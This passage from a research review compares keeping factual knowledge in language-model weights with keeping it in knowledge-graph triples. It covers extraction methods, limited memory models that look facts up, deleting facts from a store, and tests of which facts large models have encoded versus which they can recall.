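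Before merging, SocraticKG used about 5,500 tokens per article with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 1,500 for direct extraction. WikiExpert's training text was roughly 170,000 tokens per article.

### Answers with and without the original text

Chen and colleagues also tested their triples and KGGen's, with and without the source passages, on 242 questions from the WikiQA dataset about 239 Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the triples, and GPT-4o did the evaluation.

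| Extraction method | Triples and their source text (%) | Triples only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KGGen | 82.2 | 60.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 83.9 | 70.7 |

Only the right-hand column is a closed-book test. Removing the text lowered KGGen's score by 21.5 points and the newer method's by 13.2. With the text available, the two methods were 1.7 points apart, or four questions out of 242, so scores from that condition barely measure the quality of the triples. Without the text, the newer method answered 24 more questions correctly than KGGen.

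Gutfreund, Shun and Zhu warn that many test sets overlap with models' pretraining text, so even the triples-only scores may partly reflect facts stored in the answering model's weights. Chen and colleagues did not report a score for the model with neither triples nor text, so their 70.7% is best read as an upper estimate of what the triples contributed. They also could not find the code for KGGen's question-answering test, so they rebuilt the test from its description.

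### Conditions, reasons and degrees

One article that Chen and colleagues processed is about television and child development in Singapore. It found that each additional daily hour of television at 12 months was associated with an IQ 2.72 points lower at age four and a half. Adjusting for the mother's education and mental health and for differences between the children reduced the gap to 1.55 points. The table shows four ways a store could keep this finding.

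| Form | Possible entry | What is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain triple | (infant television viewing, lowers, IQ) | The two things and a direction. The amounts, ages and adjustment are gone, and an association has become a cause. |
| Typed triple | The same, with the relation labelled "causes or influences" | Software can also find every claimed influence on IQ, whatever verb each article used. |
| Triple with properties | The same, with "age: 12 months", "per daily hour: −2.72" and "adjusted: −1.55" | The numbers and conditions for which the extractor created a field. |
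| Evidence-linked triple | The same, with the original sentence attached | Everything in the sentence. |

Some models add properties without much help. Chen and colleagues report that o4-mini combined two sentences into a triple about Chinese mothers who followed traditional practices after giving birth, and attached both their share of the study group (57.2%) and the share who followed the practices (96.4%). Evidence-linked triples are the most complete of the four forms because they keep the source text, so a test that uses the attached sentences is open-book.

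Reasons are hard to capture in triples because they connect one fact to another. Choi and colleagues give the example of a passage saying that bees help plants cross-pollinate, which increases genetic diversity. KGGen and direct extraction broke up or simplified this chain, and GraphRAG missed it. SocraticKG stored both links, probably because its prompt encourages questions about why and how. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their triples may still simplify details of time and place.

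In *EGT-KG*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extracted triples from 30 papers, most of them about building materials made from soil and natural binders, and kept a short quotation or paraphrase as evidence for each triple. A language model then assigned the relations to types, either nine that a model had proposed or eleven that two materials scientists had defined. Each relation became its own node, linked to its two entities, its evidence and the passage it came from.

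In this system the graph only helps to find passages, and the answering model reads the original text. Software scores each passage in two steps:

$$S_1 = \alpha S_{\text{question}} + (1-\alpha)S_{\text{expanded}}, \qquad S_2 = \lambda S_1 + (1-\lambda)S_{\text{evidence}}$$

*S*_question measures how well the passage matches the question, and *S*_expanded measures the same match after neighbouring entities from the graph are added to the question. For a question about shrinkage cracking, the added entities might be binders or drying methods. *S*_evidence compares the question with the stored evidence. The weights α and λ were 0.7 and 0.65. Where the stored evidence could be located in a passage, the model received only the text around it, which reduced its input by 22% without lowering the scores.

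Yu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 40 questions, such as which solvent dissolves protein-based binders. Ordinary RAG averaged 72.0 out of 100 when graded by GPT-4o and 66.6 when graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full graph system raised these scores to 76.3 and 70.5. The gains were more reliable on simple factual questions than on complex ones, and the experts' types were not always better than the automatic ones.

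Without retrieval, the same models scored between 22 and 36. This low baseline is not evidence that weights hold less than triples, because the models had not been trained on the 30 papers. Yu and colleagues chose the subject partly because models were unlikely to know much about it. Some of the baseline score also came from style, since GPT-4o gave the answers an average of 75.8 for fluency and 19.4 for correctness across the five models.

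### Graphs against plain text over the same documents

Choi and colleagues compared triples with plain text on 800 of the harder questions in HotpotQA, each of which requires two connected facts. For each question, they built a graph from the documents supplied with it, found the triple closest to the question, and collected every triple within three links of it. GPT-4.1 answered from those triples alone and, for comparison, from three pieces of the original text with about the same total length as SocraticKG's triples.

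| What GPT-4.1 received | Extraction by Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Extraction by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SocraticKG triples | 27.0 | 56.4 |
| GraphRAG graph | 25.0 | 52.1 |
| Triples directly from the text | 23.9 | 39.9 |
| KGGen triples | 18.5 | 46.8 |
| Plain text of similar length | 20.1 | 47.9 |

The ranking differs from the one on MINE. With Claude Sonnet 4, direct extraction kept 86.8% of the facts on MINE but came last here, while GraphRAG kept 52.3% and came second. A question that needs two facts can be answered only if the graph connects them. Choi and colleagues measure fragmentation as (*C* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of nodes and *C* the number of separate pieces, so 0 means a fully connected graph. On the MINE articles, direct extraction scored 0.127, KGGen 0.052 and SocraticKG 0.039. KGGen's list of entities loses facts, but it gives the model a fixed set of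 names to reuse, which keeps the graph better connected. The conference version of *KGGen* similarly reports better retention than GraphRAG but only comparable accuracy in retrieval.

The comparison with plain text favours the triples because the text was short. The three pieces of text totalled 1,500 characters with Claude Sonnet 4 and 300 with Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues, whose triples-only system did much worse than RAG, gave their RAG model several times as much text. The SocraticKG result shows that good triples can hold more of the needed facts than text of the same length. If the model can read more, plain text may well do better than triples again.

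The number of documents searched matters too. Yu and colleagues also tested 200 HotpotQA questions with one 9-billion-parameter model. When each system searched only the ten paragraphs supplied with each question, ordinary RAG had an F1 of 48.6 out of 100 and the graph system 50.2. When they pooled the paragraphs for all the questions, 1,977 in total, RAG fell to 31.7 and the graph system only to 45.9. In the larger pool, RAG found all the necessary paragraphs for 36% of the questions and the graph system for 56%.

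## The same corpus kept in weights or in triples (LMLM)

MINE tested only triples, and the experiments on generated training text mostly tested only weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, came closest to testing both on the same text. They trained pairs of models of the same size on the same 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. One model in each pair was trained in the ordinary way and answered from its weights alone. The other, a limited memory language model (LMLM), could look up facts in 54.6 million triples that software had extracted from that text. At 382 million parameters, the LMLM was clearly more accurate than the ordinary model.

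### How the model learns to look facts up

An LMLM needs training text that already contains lookups. For example, an invented sentence about Marta Oliveira would read, "Marta Oliveira was born in [Marta Oliveira, birthplace → Porto] Porto." The brackets contain a lookup call with an entity, a relation and the value the store returns. The real text uses special tokens instead of brackets and arrows.

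Zhao and colleagues inserted these calls in three steps.

1. GPT-4o added lookup calls to 2,000 passages, half from SQuAD and half from Wikipedia. Its instructions were to mark every single fact and to place each call only after the text had mentioned the entity and the relation.
2. The researchers briefly trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on such calls and deleted the 10% that it predicted worst. GPT-4o could read a whole passage at once, so some of its calls depended on words that came later, which a model writing from left to right could not know.
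3. They trained another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the annotator, on the cleaned passages and ran it over the rest of the corpus.

The annotator's calls became the triple store, and the annotated text became the LMLM's training data. The annotator had no schema and produced 8.5 million different relation labels, so each label occurs in only about six triples on average.

Training uses the ordinary prediction loss with one change, a mask *m*:

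$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask is 0 for the returned value and the token that closes the call, and 1 everywhere else, so training never pushes the model to produce "Porto" inside the brackets. It does push the model to produce the second "Porto", but by then the word is already in the text and the model only has to copy it. The model has to learn when to look something up and how to word the query.

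When the trained model writes a query, software turns the entity and relation into a vector and finds the stored entry with the most similar vector, so a query for "place of birth" can match an entry for "birthplace". If the similarity is below 0.6, the software returns "unknown". Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the store, but it then wrote worse biographies.

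Fuzzy matching can return an answer to a different question. In one biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter LMLM looked up the year he joined a club and received the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, then looked up his manager and received "Japan national team". The model filled in a year and a manager's name from its weights. It still correctly described him as a footballer, while its ordinary counterpart wrote that Ko Itakura was an album by the singer Koda Kumi.

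### Results for models of equal size

In the main test, FactScore, a model writes short biographies. Software splits each one into single claims, and the score is the share of claims that a trusted source supports. The T-REx test uses the LAMA facts whose missing word comes last in the sentence, and an answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first five words. The PopQA questions are about entities with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month.

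| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM with lookups switched off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 21.1 | 47.8 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The LMLM came within about two points of LLaMA 2, a model 18 times its size, on FactScore and T-REx. It beat LLaMA 2 by more than 20 points on PopQA. LLaMA 2 was not trained on the same text, so only the first two rows compare weights and triples directly.

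An earlier version of the work, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of claims per biography. The ordinary model made about 32, of which roughly 5 were supported. The LMLM made about 34, of which roughly 11 were supported, so about two thirds of its claims were still unsupported.

Two details weaken the T-REx result. The researchers forced the LMLM to do a lookup at the missing word, so the test did not measure whether it would do one unprompted. The 2025 version also reports P@1, which counts only the first word, and on that measure the 382-million-parameter models were nearly tied at 34.5% and 34.6%. One possible reason is that many returned values are lists or phrases that contain the right word but do not begin with it.

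The LMLM scored 13.5 points below the ordinary model on T-REx with lookups switched off, so training had moved many facts out of the weights. It still got 38.5%, partly because some facts remained in the weights and partly because context makes some answers easy to guess.

Lookups helped more with some facts than with others. In a further experiment with a 176-million-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped to predict the words after it. The birth date of the American politician Joseph Avellone ranked near the top, and the location of Kagoshima District in Kagoshima Prefecture, which can be guessed from the name, ranked near the bottom. The model's FactScore was 10.1 with all the facts left to the weights, 26.1 with the top half moved into the store, and 30.6 with all of them moved, so the top half provided almost four fifths of the gain.

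### Model size and the cost of the comparison

The ordinary models were small for the amount of text. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 382-million-parameter model could hold about 764 million bits. That is 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million triples, too few to store a birth date. The models were also trained for only eight passes over the corpus, far fewer than the 1,000 exposures used to measure that capacity. Many triples repeat a fact or are easy to guess, so they take less space to store, but the ordinary models still had little chance of learning most of the rare facts.

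The ordinary model also read Wikipedia only in the original wording, without the rewritten texts that helped so much in the experiments on EntiGraph and Active Reading. Running the annotator took about 1.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary model, and training the LMLM took 1.7 times as much because the lookup calls make the text longer, for a total of about 3.2 times. Zhao and colleagues did not test what the ordinary model could have learned if they had used the same computation to rewrite its text.

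A larger model would probably close some of the gap. The LMLM's lead on T-REx fell from 7.8 points at 176 million parameters to 6.1 at 382 million, and its lead on FactScore fell from 20.5 to 17.9. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, beat the LMLM on both tests using only its weights. But on rare entities it scored 29.4%, less than 7 points above the small ordinary model and 21 points below the LMLM. Triples are therefore likely to keep their advantage for rare facts in much larger models, but may lose it for well-known ones.

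The small scale also makes it hard to tell whether moving facts out of the weights harms other abilities. On five tests of language understanding, both 382-million-parameter models averaged about 38%, not far above the 31% expected from guessing.

### A second comparison, with a store of text

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a better annotator, which processed whole articles instead of only the first 1,024 tokens and produced about 145 million triples. It also introduced an LMLM that stores short passages of text instead of triples. The table gives scores for 360-million-parameter models trained only on Wikipedia.

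| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM with triples | LMLM with text passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |

The triples still more than doubled the FactScore, but their lead on T-REx shrank to 1.1 points, about the margin of error. In this experiment the model had to start each lookup itself. When Feldman and colleagues forced their new model to do a lookup on T-REx, its score rose by 5.6 points, so forced lookups may explain much of the earlier lead. The triples' lead on PopQA also fell from 28.1 points to 10.4. Zhao and colleagues had used GPT-4 to rewrite each question as a sentence to complete, which is easier for a model that has not learned to answer questions.

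The new model produces a token that signals a lookup instead of writing out a query. The software then uses the model's internal vector at that point to search an index of 240 million passages, most of them a name, date or short phrase. During training, a second loss term brings that vector close to the vector for a question that the passage answers, such as "Where was Marta Oliveira born?" A passage does not have to fit into a triple, and the vector can reflect everything the model has written so far.

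The search method seems to matter more than the format. Feldman and colleagues trained another version that wrote its lookups as plain-English questions. It used the same annotated text, which for this test also included 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. It scored 15.4% on TriviaQA and 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, while the version that searched by vector scored 36.9% and 21.7%. The model with triples scored almost the same on TriviaQA as the plain-English version, although their training texts differ.

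The 360-million-parameter model scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, after training on about 90 billion tokens. WikiExpert had a similar score on the original test, but its model and training text were many times larger. For obscure facts, a store of triples can therefore replace a great deal of model size and training, if the model can find the right entry.

Finding that entry was the main difficulty. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers to PopQA questions. In 32 cases the lookup returned the wrong passage, in 12 the model never looked up the needed fact, and in one it received the right answer but didn't use it. When the model was asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the lookup returned a cinematographer's name, apparently because the search matched the word "photo". Some of the 32 errors came from ambiguous questions, such as who wrote *Rage*,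 which is the title of at least five books.

### Comparison with RAG

Zhao and colleagues also compared their 355-million-parameter LMLM with RAG, which gave the answering model four 100-word Wikipedia passages from a keyword search.

| Model (355 million parameters) | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
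| Ordinary model trained by Zhao and colleagues | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The 2025 version labels OpenAI's GPT-2 as "standard", the name it uses elsewhere for the researchers' own ordinary model. That table therefore appears to show the LMLM gaining 30.3 points on T-REx over a model with the same training text, but the true gain was 13.8. The 2026 version corrects the label, but the RAG system still uses OpenAI's model, which was not trained on the researchers' Wikipedia corpus. The comparison therefore changes both the training text and the source of the facts.

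RAG's high score on T-REx is expected because the test sentences come from Wikipedia and the search can find them word for word. Its low FactScore may be because GPT-2 makes poor use of the retrieved text. For a biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, the search returned his birth date and several of his dramas, but the model wrote vaguely about "complex emotions" and mentioned none of them.

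Feldman and colleagues ran RAG on an ordinary model that they had trained on the same mixture of web pages and Wikipedia as their LMLM.

| Model (360 million parameters) | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| LMLM with text passages | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| LMLM with text passages, plus RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

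RAG did better on TriviaQA and T-REx, and the LMLM did better on the two sets of obscure facts. Using both gave the highest score on every test. This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-2, but it involves no triples.

### Deleting and editing facts

Deleting a row removes a fact from a triple store, but removing a fact from weights requires further training, which may damage other knowledge. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches with TOFU, a test of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns all of them and must then forget 5%. Ideally, it becomes indistinguishable from a model that never saw that 5%. A statistical test compares the two models, and a *p*-value above 0.05 counts as success. A separate utility score measures how well the model still answers everything else.

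| Method | Utility | *p*-value for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.60 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Model that never saw the deleted facts | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO (further training) | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (further training) | 0.58 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| LMLM based on Llama 3.2 1B, rows deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM with 382 million parameters, rows deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Of the two training methods, NPO made the model forget the facts but reduced its utility by a quarter, while SimNPO preserved utility but did not make the model forget. Both LMLMs passed the forgetting test after the rows were deleted, and Zhao and colleagues report that the deletion did not reduce utility. The LMLMs' utility was already lower before the deletion, and part of the score is calculated differently for them.

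TOFU is an easy case for a store, because GPT-4o annotated all the invented facts and the researchers assumed that the store contained every one of them. In ordinary text the annotator will miss some mentions of a fact, and the model may then learn it in its weights, where deleting a row from the store does not remove it. Because matching is fuzzy, a search after a deletion may also return the closest remaining entry, such as the birthplace of someone with a similar name, if it is similar enough.

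Editing works the same way, by changing the value in a row. On a test with questions that combine several facts, some of them deliberately changed, the 382-million-parameter LMLM answered 69.6% correctly after the researchers edited its store. Two earlier methods, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8% and 19.3%. The LMLM had first trained on more than 5,000 similar questions. Its store for this test was a correct graph supplied with the benchmark, so the result measures how well the model uses edited facts and does not account for errors in extraction.

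### Triples as training text

Triples can also be used as training text, which puts their facts into weights. *SKILL* (Moiseev, Dong et al., 2022) tested whether T5 learns more from 35.7 million Wikidata triples or from 15.6 million sentences that a model had written from those triples. A training example made from a triple might read "Pulp Fiction, award received, ___", and the matching sentence "Quentin Tarantino won the ___ in 1994 for Pulp Fiction." In both cases T5 had to fill in "Palme d'Or".

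Half of the training text was ordinary web text, so the researchers trained another copy on the web text alone as a control. They then fine-tuned every version on questions and answers and tested it closed-book. The table gives exact-match scores for the version with 11 billion parameters.

| Extra training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
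| Web text only | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
| Triples | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |
| Sentences | 45.9 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

Triples did as well as sentences or slightly better, but neither helped much. Even on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, where single Wikidata triples answer most of the questions, triples added less than 3 points to the original model's score. The larger versions of T5 gained more than the smaller ones, which may have been too small to store so many facts. The sentences were plain restatements of the triples, so this experiment did not test the varied rewording that helps models retrieve what they have read.

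The gain was much larger when the collection was small enough for the model to memorise. Moiseev and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter T5 on the 134,741 curated triples from WikiMovies for about 380 passes. Its score on single-fact questions in MetaQA, which were made from those triples, rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. Miller and colleagues' network, which looked up answers in the curated triples, had answered 93.9% of the similar WikiMovies questions correctly. The questions and scoring differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that weights lose a considerable share of the facts even under favourable conditions.

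Scores on questions that combine facts hardly improved with training. On two-step questions, such as "Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr?", the score rose from 32.7% to 33.6%, and on three-step questions it rose from 42.3% to 43.4%. The model had trained on each triple separately and had not learned to follow links between them. Scores before training were higher on three-step questions, probably because these have more acceptable answers or more common ones.

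### One adapter for each film

If one set of weights cannot hold a whole graph reliably, engineers can divide the graph among several adapters, as Figuerola Hurtado did with documents. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* describes a bank of adapters, one for each of 150 films from MetaQA. The researchers wrote out each film's triples as short statements, trained its adapter on those statements and eight questions, and held out four other questions for testing. The base model was Qwen3.5-2B, which knew almost nothing about these films.

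With the film's own adapter in place, exact match rose from 0.7% to 25.0% on relations treated as having a single answer, such as director, writer and release year. This is still far from reliable, whereas a lookup in the original triples would have found every answer. For relations with several answers, exact match was zero because the model wrote longer responses, but 85% of its answers about a film's tags contained at least one correct tag. Training on fluent prose worked about as well as training on fixed templates, which agrees with the results for T5.

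A bank of adapters also needs a way to choose the right one. The researchers set aside the adapters of 30 films and searched the other 120 for substitutes, either by comparing the question with each film's facts or by comparing the adapters' weights. The substitutes did not improve on the base model, which scored 1.7% on these questions. With the film's own adapter, the model scored 30.0%.

The right adapter was not among the candidates, so this result does not show a failure to find it. Comparing the texts did find related films, such as two by the same director, but an adapter for one film does not contain the facts about another. Most MetaQA questions name the film, so matching the title would often select the correct adapter. A triple store also needs this kind of entity linking. The researchers had excluded films with shared titles from the test, because one adapter would have learned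 contradictory answers to the same question.

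## What current models have encoded and what they can recall

The experiments in the last few sections mostly used small models so that researchers could control the training text. Commercial models are trained on far more text, which their developers do not publish. When such a model gives a wrong closed-book answer, its weights may lack the fact, or they may encode it but the question failed to elicit it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes these two cases and applies it to 13 models. The strongest models had encoded nearly every fact in the test, but they could not recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first.

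### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues had a language model extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten test items for each. Every fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, one article states that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. A direct question gives the band and asks for the bassist, and a reverse question does the opposite.

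The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model can complete the statement in its original setting. They give the model the opening of the article, typically about 100 words, stopping just before the answer, and ask it to continue. In a variant, the text ends with a question instead of an unfinished sentence. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse.

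The researchers collected eight answers to each item, and another model marked them. If *c* answers to item *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the definitions are

$$g(q)=\frac{c}{c+i},\qquad \text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for some } q\in E_f,\qquad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for all } q\in Q_f$$

where *E*_f contains the two items with the passage and *Q*_f the four questions without it. Reasoning was always off for the items in *E*_f, so that the model could not work out an answer it had not stored. The models answered the four questions once with reasoning and once without.

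| Model | Encoded (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known only with reasoning (%) | Encoded but not known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

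The last three columns show encoded facts as a percentage of all facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite having encoded them. With reasoning, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 in every column, so closed-book knowledge does not always grow from one release to the next.

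Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it encodes more than what it can recall. In the Gemma family, encoded facts that the model could not recall grew from 13% of all facts at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. That share can grow even when recall improves, because a larger model encodes more facts. The share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, so size helped with both encoding and recall.

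### How sound the measure is

The definition of knowing a fact is stricter than the definition of encoding it, since a model needs four successes out of four to know a fact but only one out of two to encode it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each item, with or without the passage, and the results were independent, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. In reality, a model that answers one question about a fact is more likely to answer the others, so the gap is smaller.

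The strict definition of knowing a fact, which requires answering both direct and both reverse questions, still matters for GPT-5. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If the definition required only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 could not recall would fall from 35% to 17%.

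The passage may also help a model guess. An article that has already named a band's singer, drummer and keyboard player leaves fewer candidates for its bassist. Calderon and colleagues removed items that seemed guessable, and the smallest model passed the test for only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage. Stronger models may guess better. Testing them on passages about events after their training would measure how well they guess, because they could not have encoded those facts.

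Errors in the other direction are rare. Fewer than 0.5% of the facts were known without reasoning but failed the encoding test. The main results held when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, and a second marking model agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

The encoding test is close to a recitation test. The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person would have passed it, yet answered fewer than one question in ten. The 95–98% scores therefore show that the leading models can reproduce statements from Wikipedia in context. Scores would probably be lower for facts from less widely copied sources.

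### Rare facts and reverse questions

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 94.5% of rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. For the largest models, poor scores on rare facts now come more from failed recall than from a lack of capacity, which was the main explanation in earlier studies. However, page views are an imperfect guide to how often a fact occurs in training text.

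Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, as expected from the experiments with invented biographies. When the same questions were multiple choice, the reverse versions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the link in both directions but could not recall it in reverse.

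The multiple-choice result may have another explanation. The options for "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson?" include Love and Money, so a model can start from each band and check whether Paterson was its bassist. This uses the fact only in the direction given in the article, so correct answers to these questions are weak evidence that the weights also encode the link from person to band.

Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. This is compatible with the results of Faghih and colleagues, because these comparisons used overall scores, in which gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

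### What reasoning recovers

With reasoning turned on, models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Because the questions need no intermediate steps, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. This agrees with the results of Gekhman and colleagues.

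They considered whether reasoning helps only because a model tries more varied answers and so is right more often by luck. If so, reasoning would raise the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts but would not make the model right nearly every time. For Gemini 3 and GPT-5, reasoning made both outcomes more common. The Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and were only instructed to, gave occasional correct answers more often but became less consistent.

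Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It added 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. However, reasoning takes extra computation, and to know when to use it, a model would have to notice that its first answer is unreliable. Calderon and colleagues also suggest adding generated questions and answers to pretraining text, which is similar to the method that produced WikiExpert.

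### Questions matched to a model's training documents

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tests nanochat, a family of small models trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. Gu and colleagues could therefore look up what their models had read, whereas Calderon and colleagues had to infer it.

For each question in the validation sets of Natural Questions and SQuAD, they ran a keyword search over the collection and kept any of the top 100 pages that contained the reference answer. A language model then read the text around the answer and judged whether it answered the question, since the right words can appear by coincidence. For example, the reference answer to a question about last year's women's college basketball champions is South Carolina, and the search found a page about a different team's loss to South Carolina.

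The collection contained an answer to 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items. On the remaining questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.8% and 1.5% closed-book, so sorting the questions this way seems to work. The next table covers the questions with an answer in the collection. A model's answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, and each figure is an average over two or three trained copies of a model.

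| Model size | Natural Questions, closed-book (%) | Natural Questions, training page shown (%) | SQuAD, closed-book (%) | SQuAD, training page shown (%) | SQuAD, original passage shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 1.9 billion | 19.7 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| 2.2 billion | 24.6 | 49.5 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 70.4 |

Showing the two larger models about 200 words from a page in the training collection at least doubled their scores on Natural Questions and more than tripled them on SQuAD. The original SQuAD passages helped still more, since the questions were written from them. Gu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to memorise. But it also failed almost every question when the text it was shown contained the answer, so its closed-book score is poor evidence about what its weights hold.

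Gu and colleagues also grouped the questions by the number of pages that answer them: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and more than 50. Most questions fell into the two lowest groups. The larger models' closed-book accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest. When the models could see a page containing the answer, accuracy still rose with the number of pages, but less steeply. The page counts are approximate because the search looked at no more than 100 pages per question.

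The models also did slightly better on open-book questions when the training collection contained the answer. Given the original SQuAD passage, the 1.9- and 2.2-billion-parameter models scored 10 to 13 points higher on these questions than on the others. The difference was only 4 to 6 points when a language model judged the answers. One explanation is that long answers are both less likely to occur word for word on a web page and harder to reproduce exactly, so the first score, which is stricter, exaggerates the benefit of having read the fact before.

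When Gu and colleagues gave one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models a page without the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 22.6% to 19.4%, as judged by a language model. It scored 49.2% with the right page, but only 37.8% when four irrelevant pages came between that page and the question. Irrelevant entries do not affect the result of an exact lookup in a triple store.

### Limiting a model to valid answers

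Under exact match, a model also loses marks when it uses a different name from the one on the reference list. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, avoided this problem by restricting what the model can write. They first collected every object of the relevant relation in YAGO, a cleaned-up version of Wikidata, and arranged the names in a tree. At each step, the model can generate only tokens that continue a name in the tree. If the list has "RATP Group" as the owner of a Paris metro station, the model cannot lose the mark by writing out what RATP stands for. A separator token lets it give several answers.

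On 19,137 questions made from YAGO triples, the restriction raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 33.0%. The 8B model with the restriction did as well as the 70B model without it. On KAMEL, which has more specialised relations, the 70B model's score rose from 8.7% to 32.0%.

The list standardises names, but it also indicates what kind of answer is expected and rules out most wrong ones. In one example, the model gave the language of an Indian television series as Punjabi without the list and correctly answered Hindi with it. To separate the two effects, El Hamdani and colleagues allowed any of 3.6 million YAGO entities as an answer to every question. The 70-billion-parameter model then scored 35.8%, only 3.5 points above its unrestricted score, and the smaller model scored 29.1%, a gain of 8.3 points.

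Much of the improvement, especially for the larger model, therefore came from the short list. That list comes from a knowledge base, so the 46.0% is not a purely closed-book score. The frequency baseline scored only 5.1%, so the models were doing much more than choosing popular names.

### Asking a model for everything it knows

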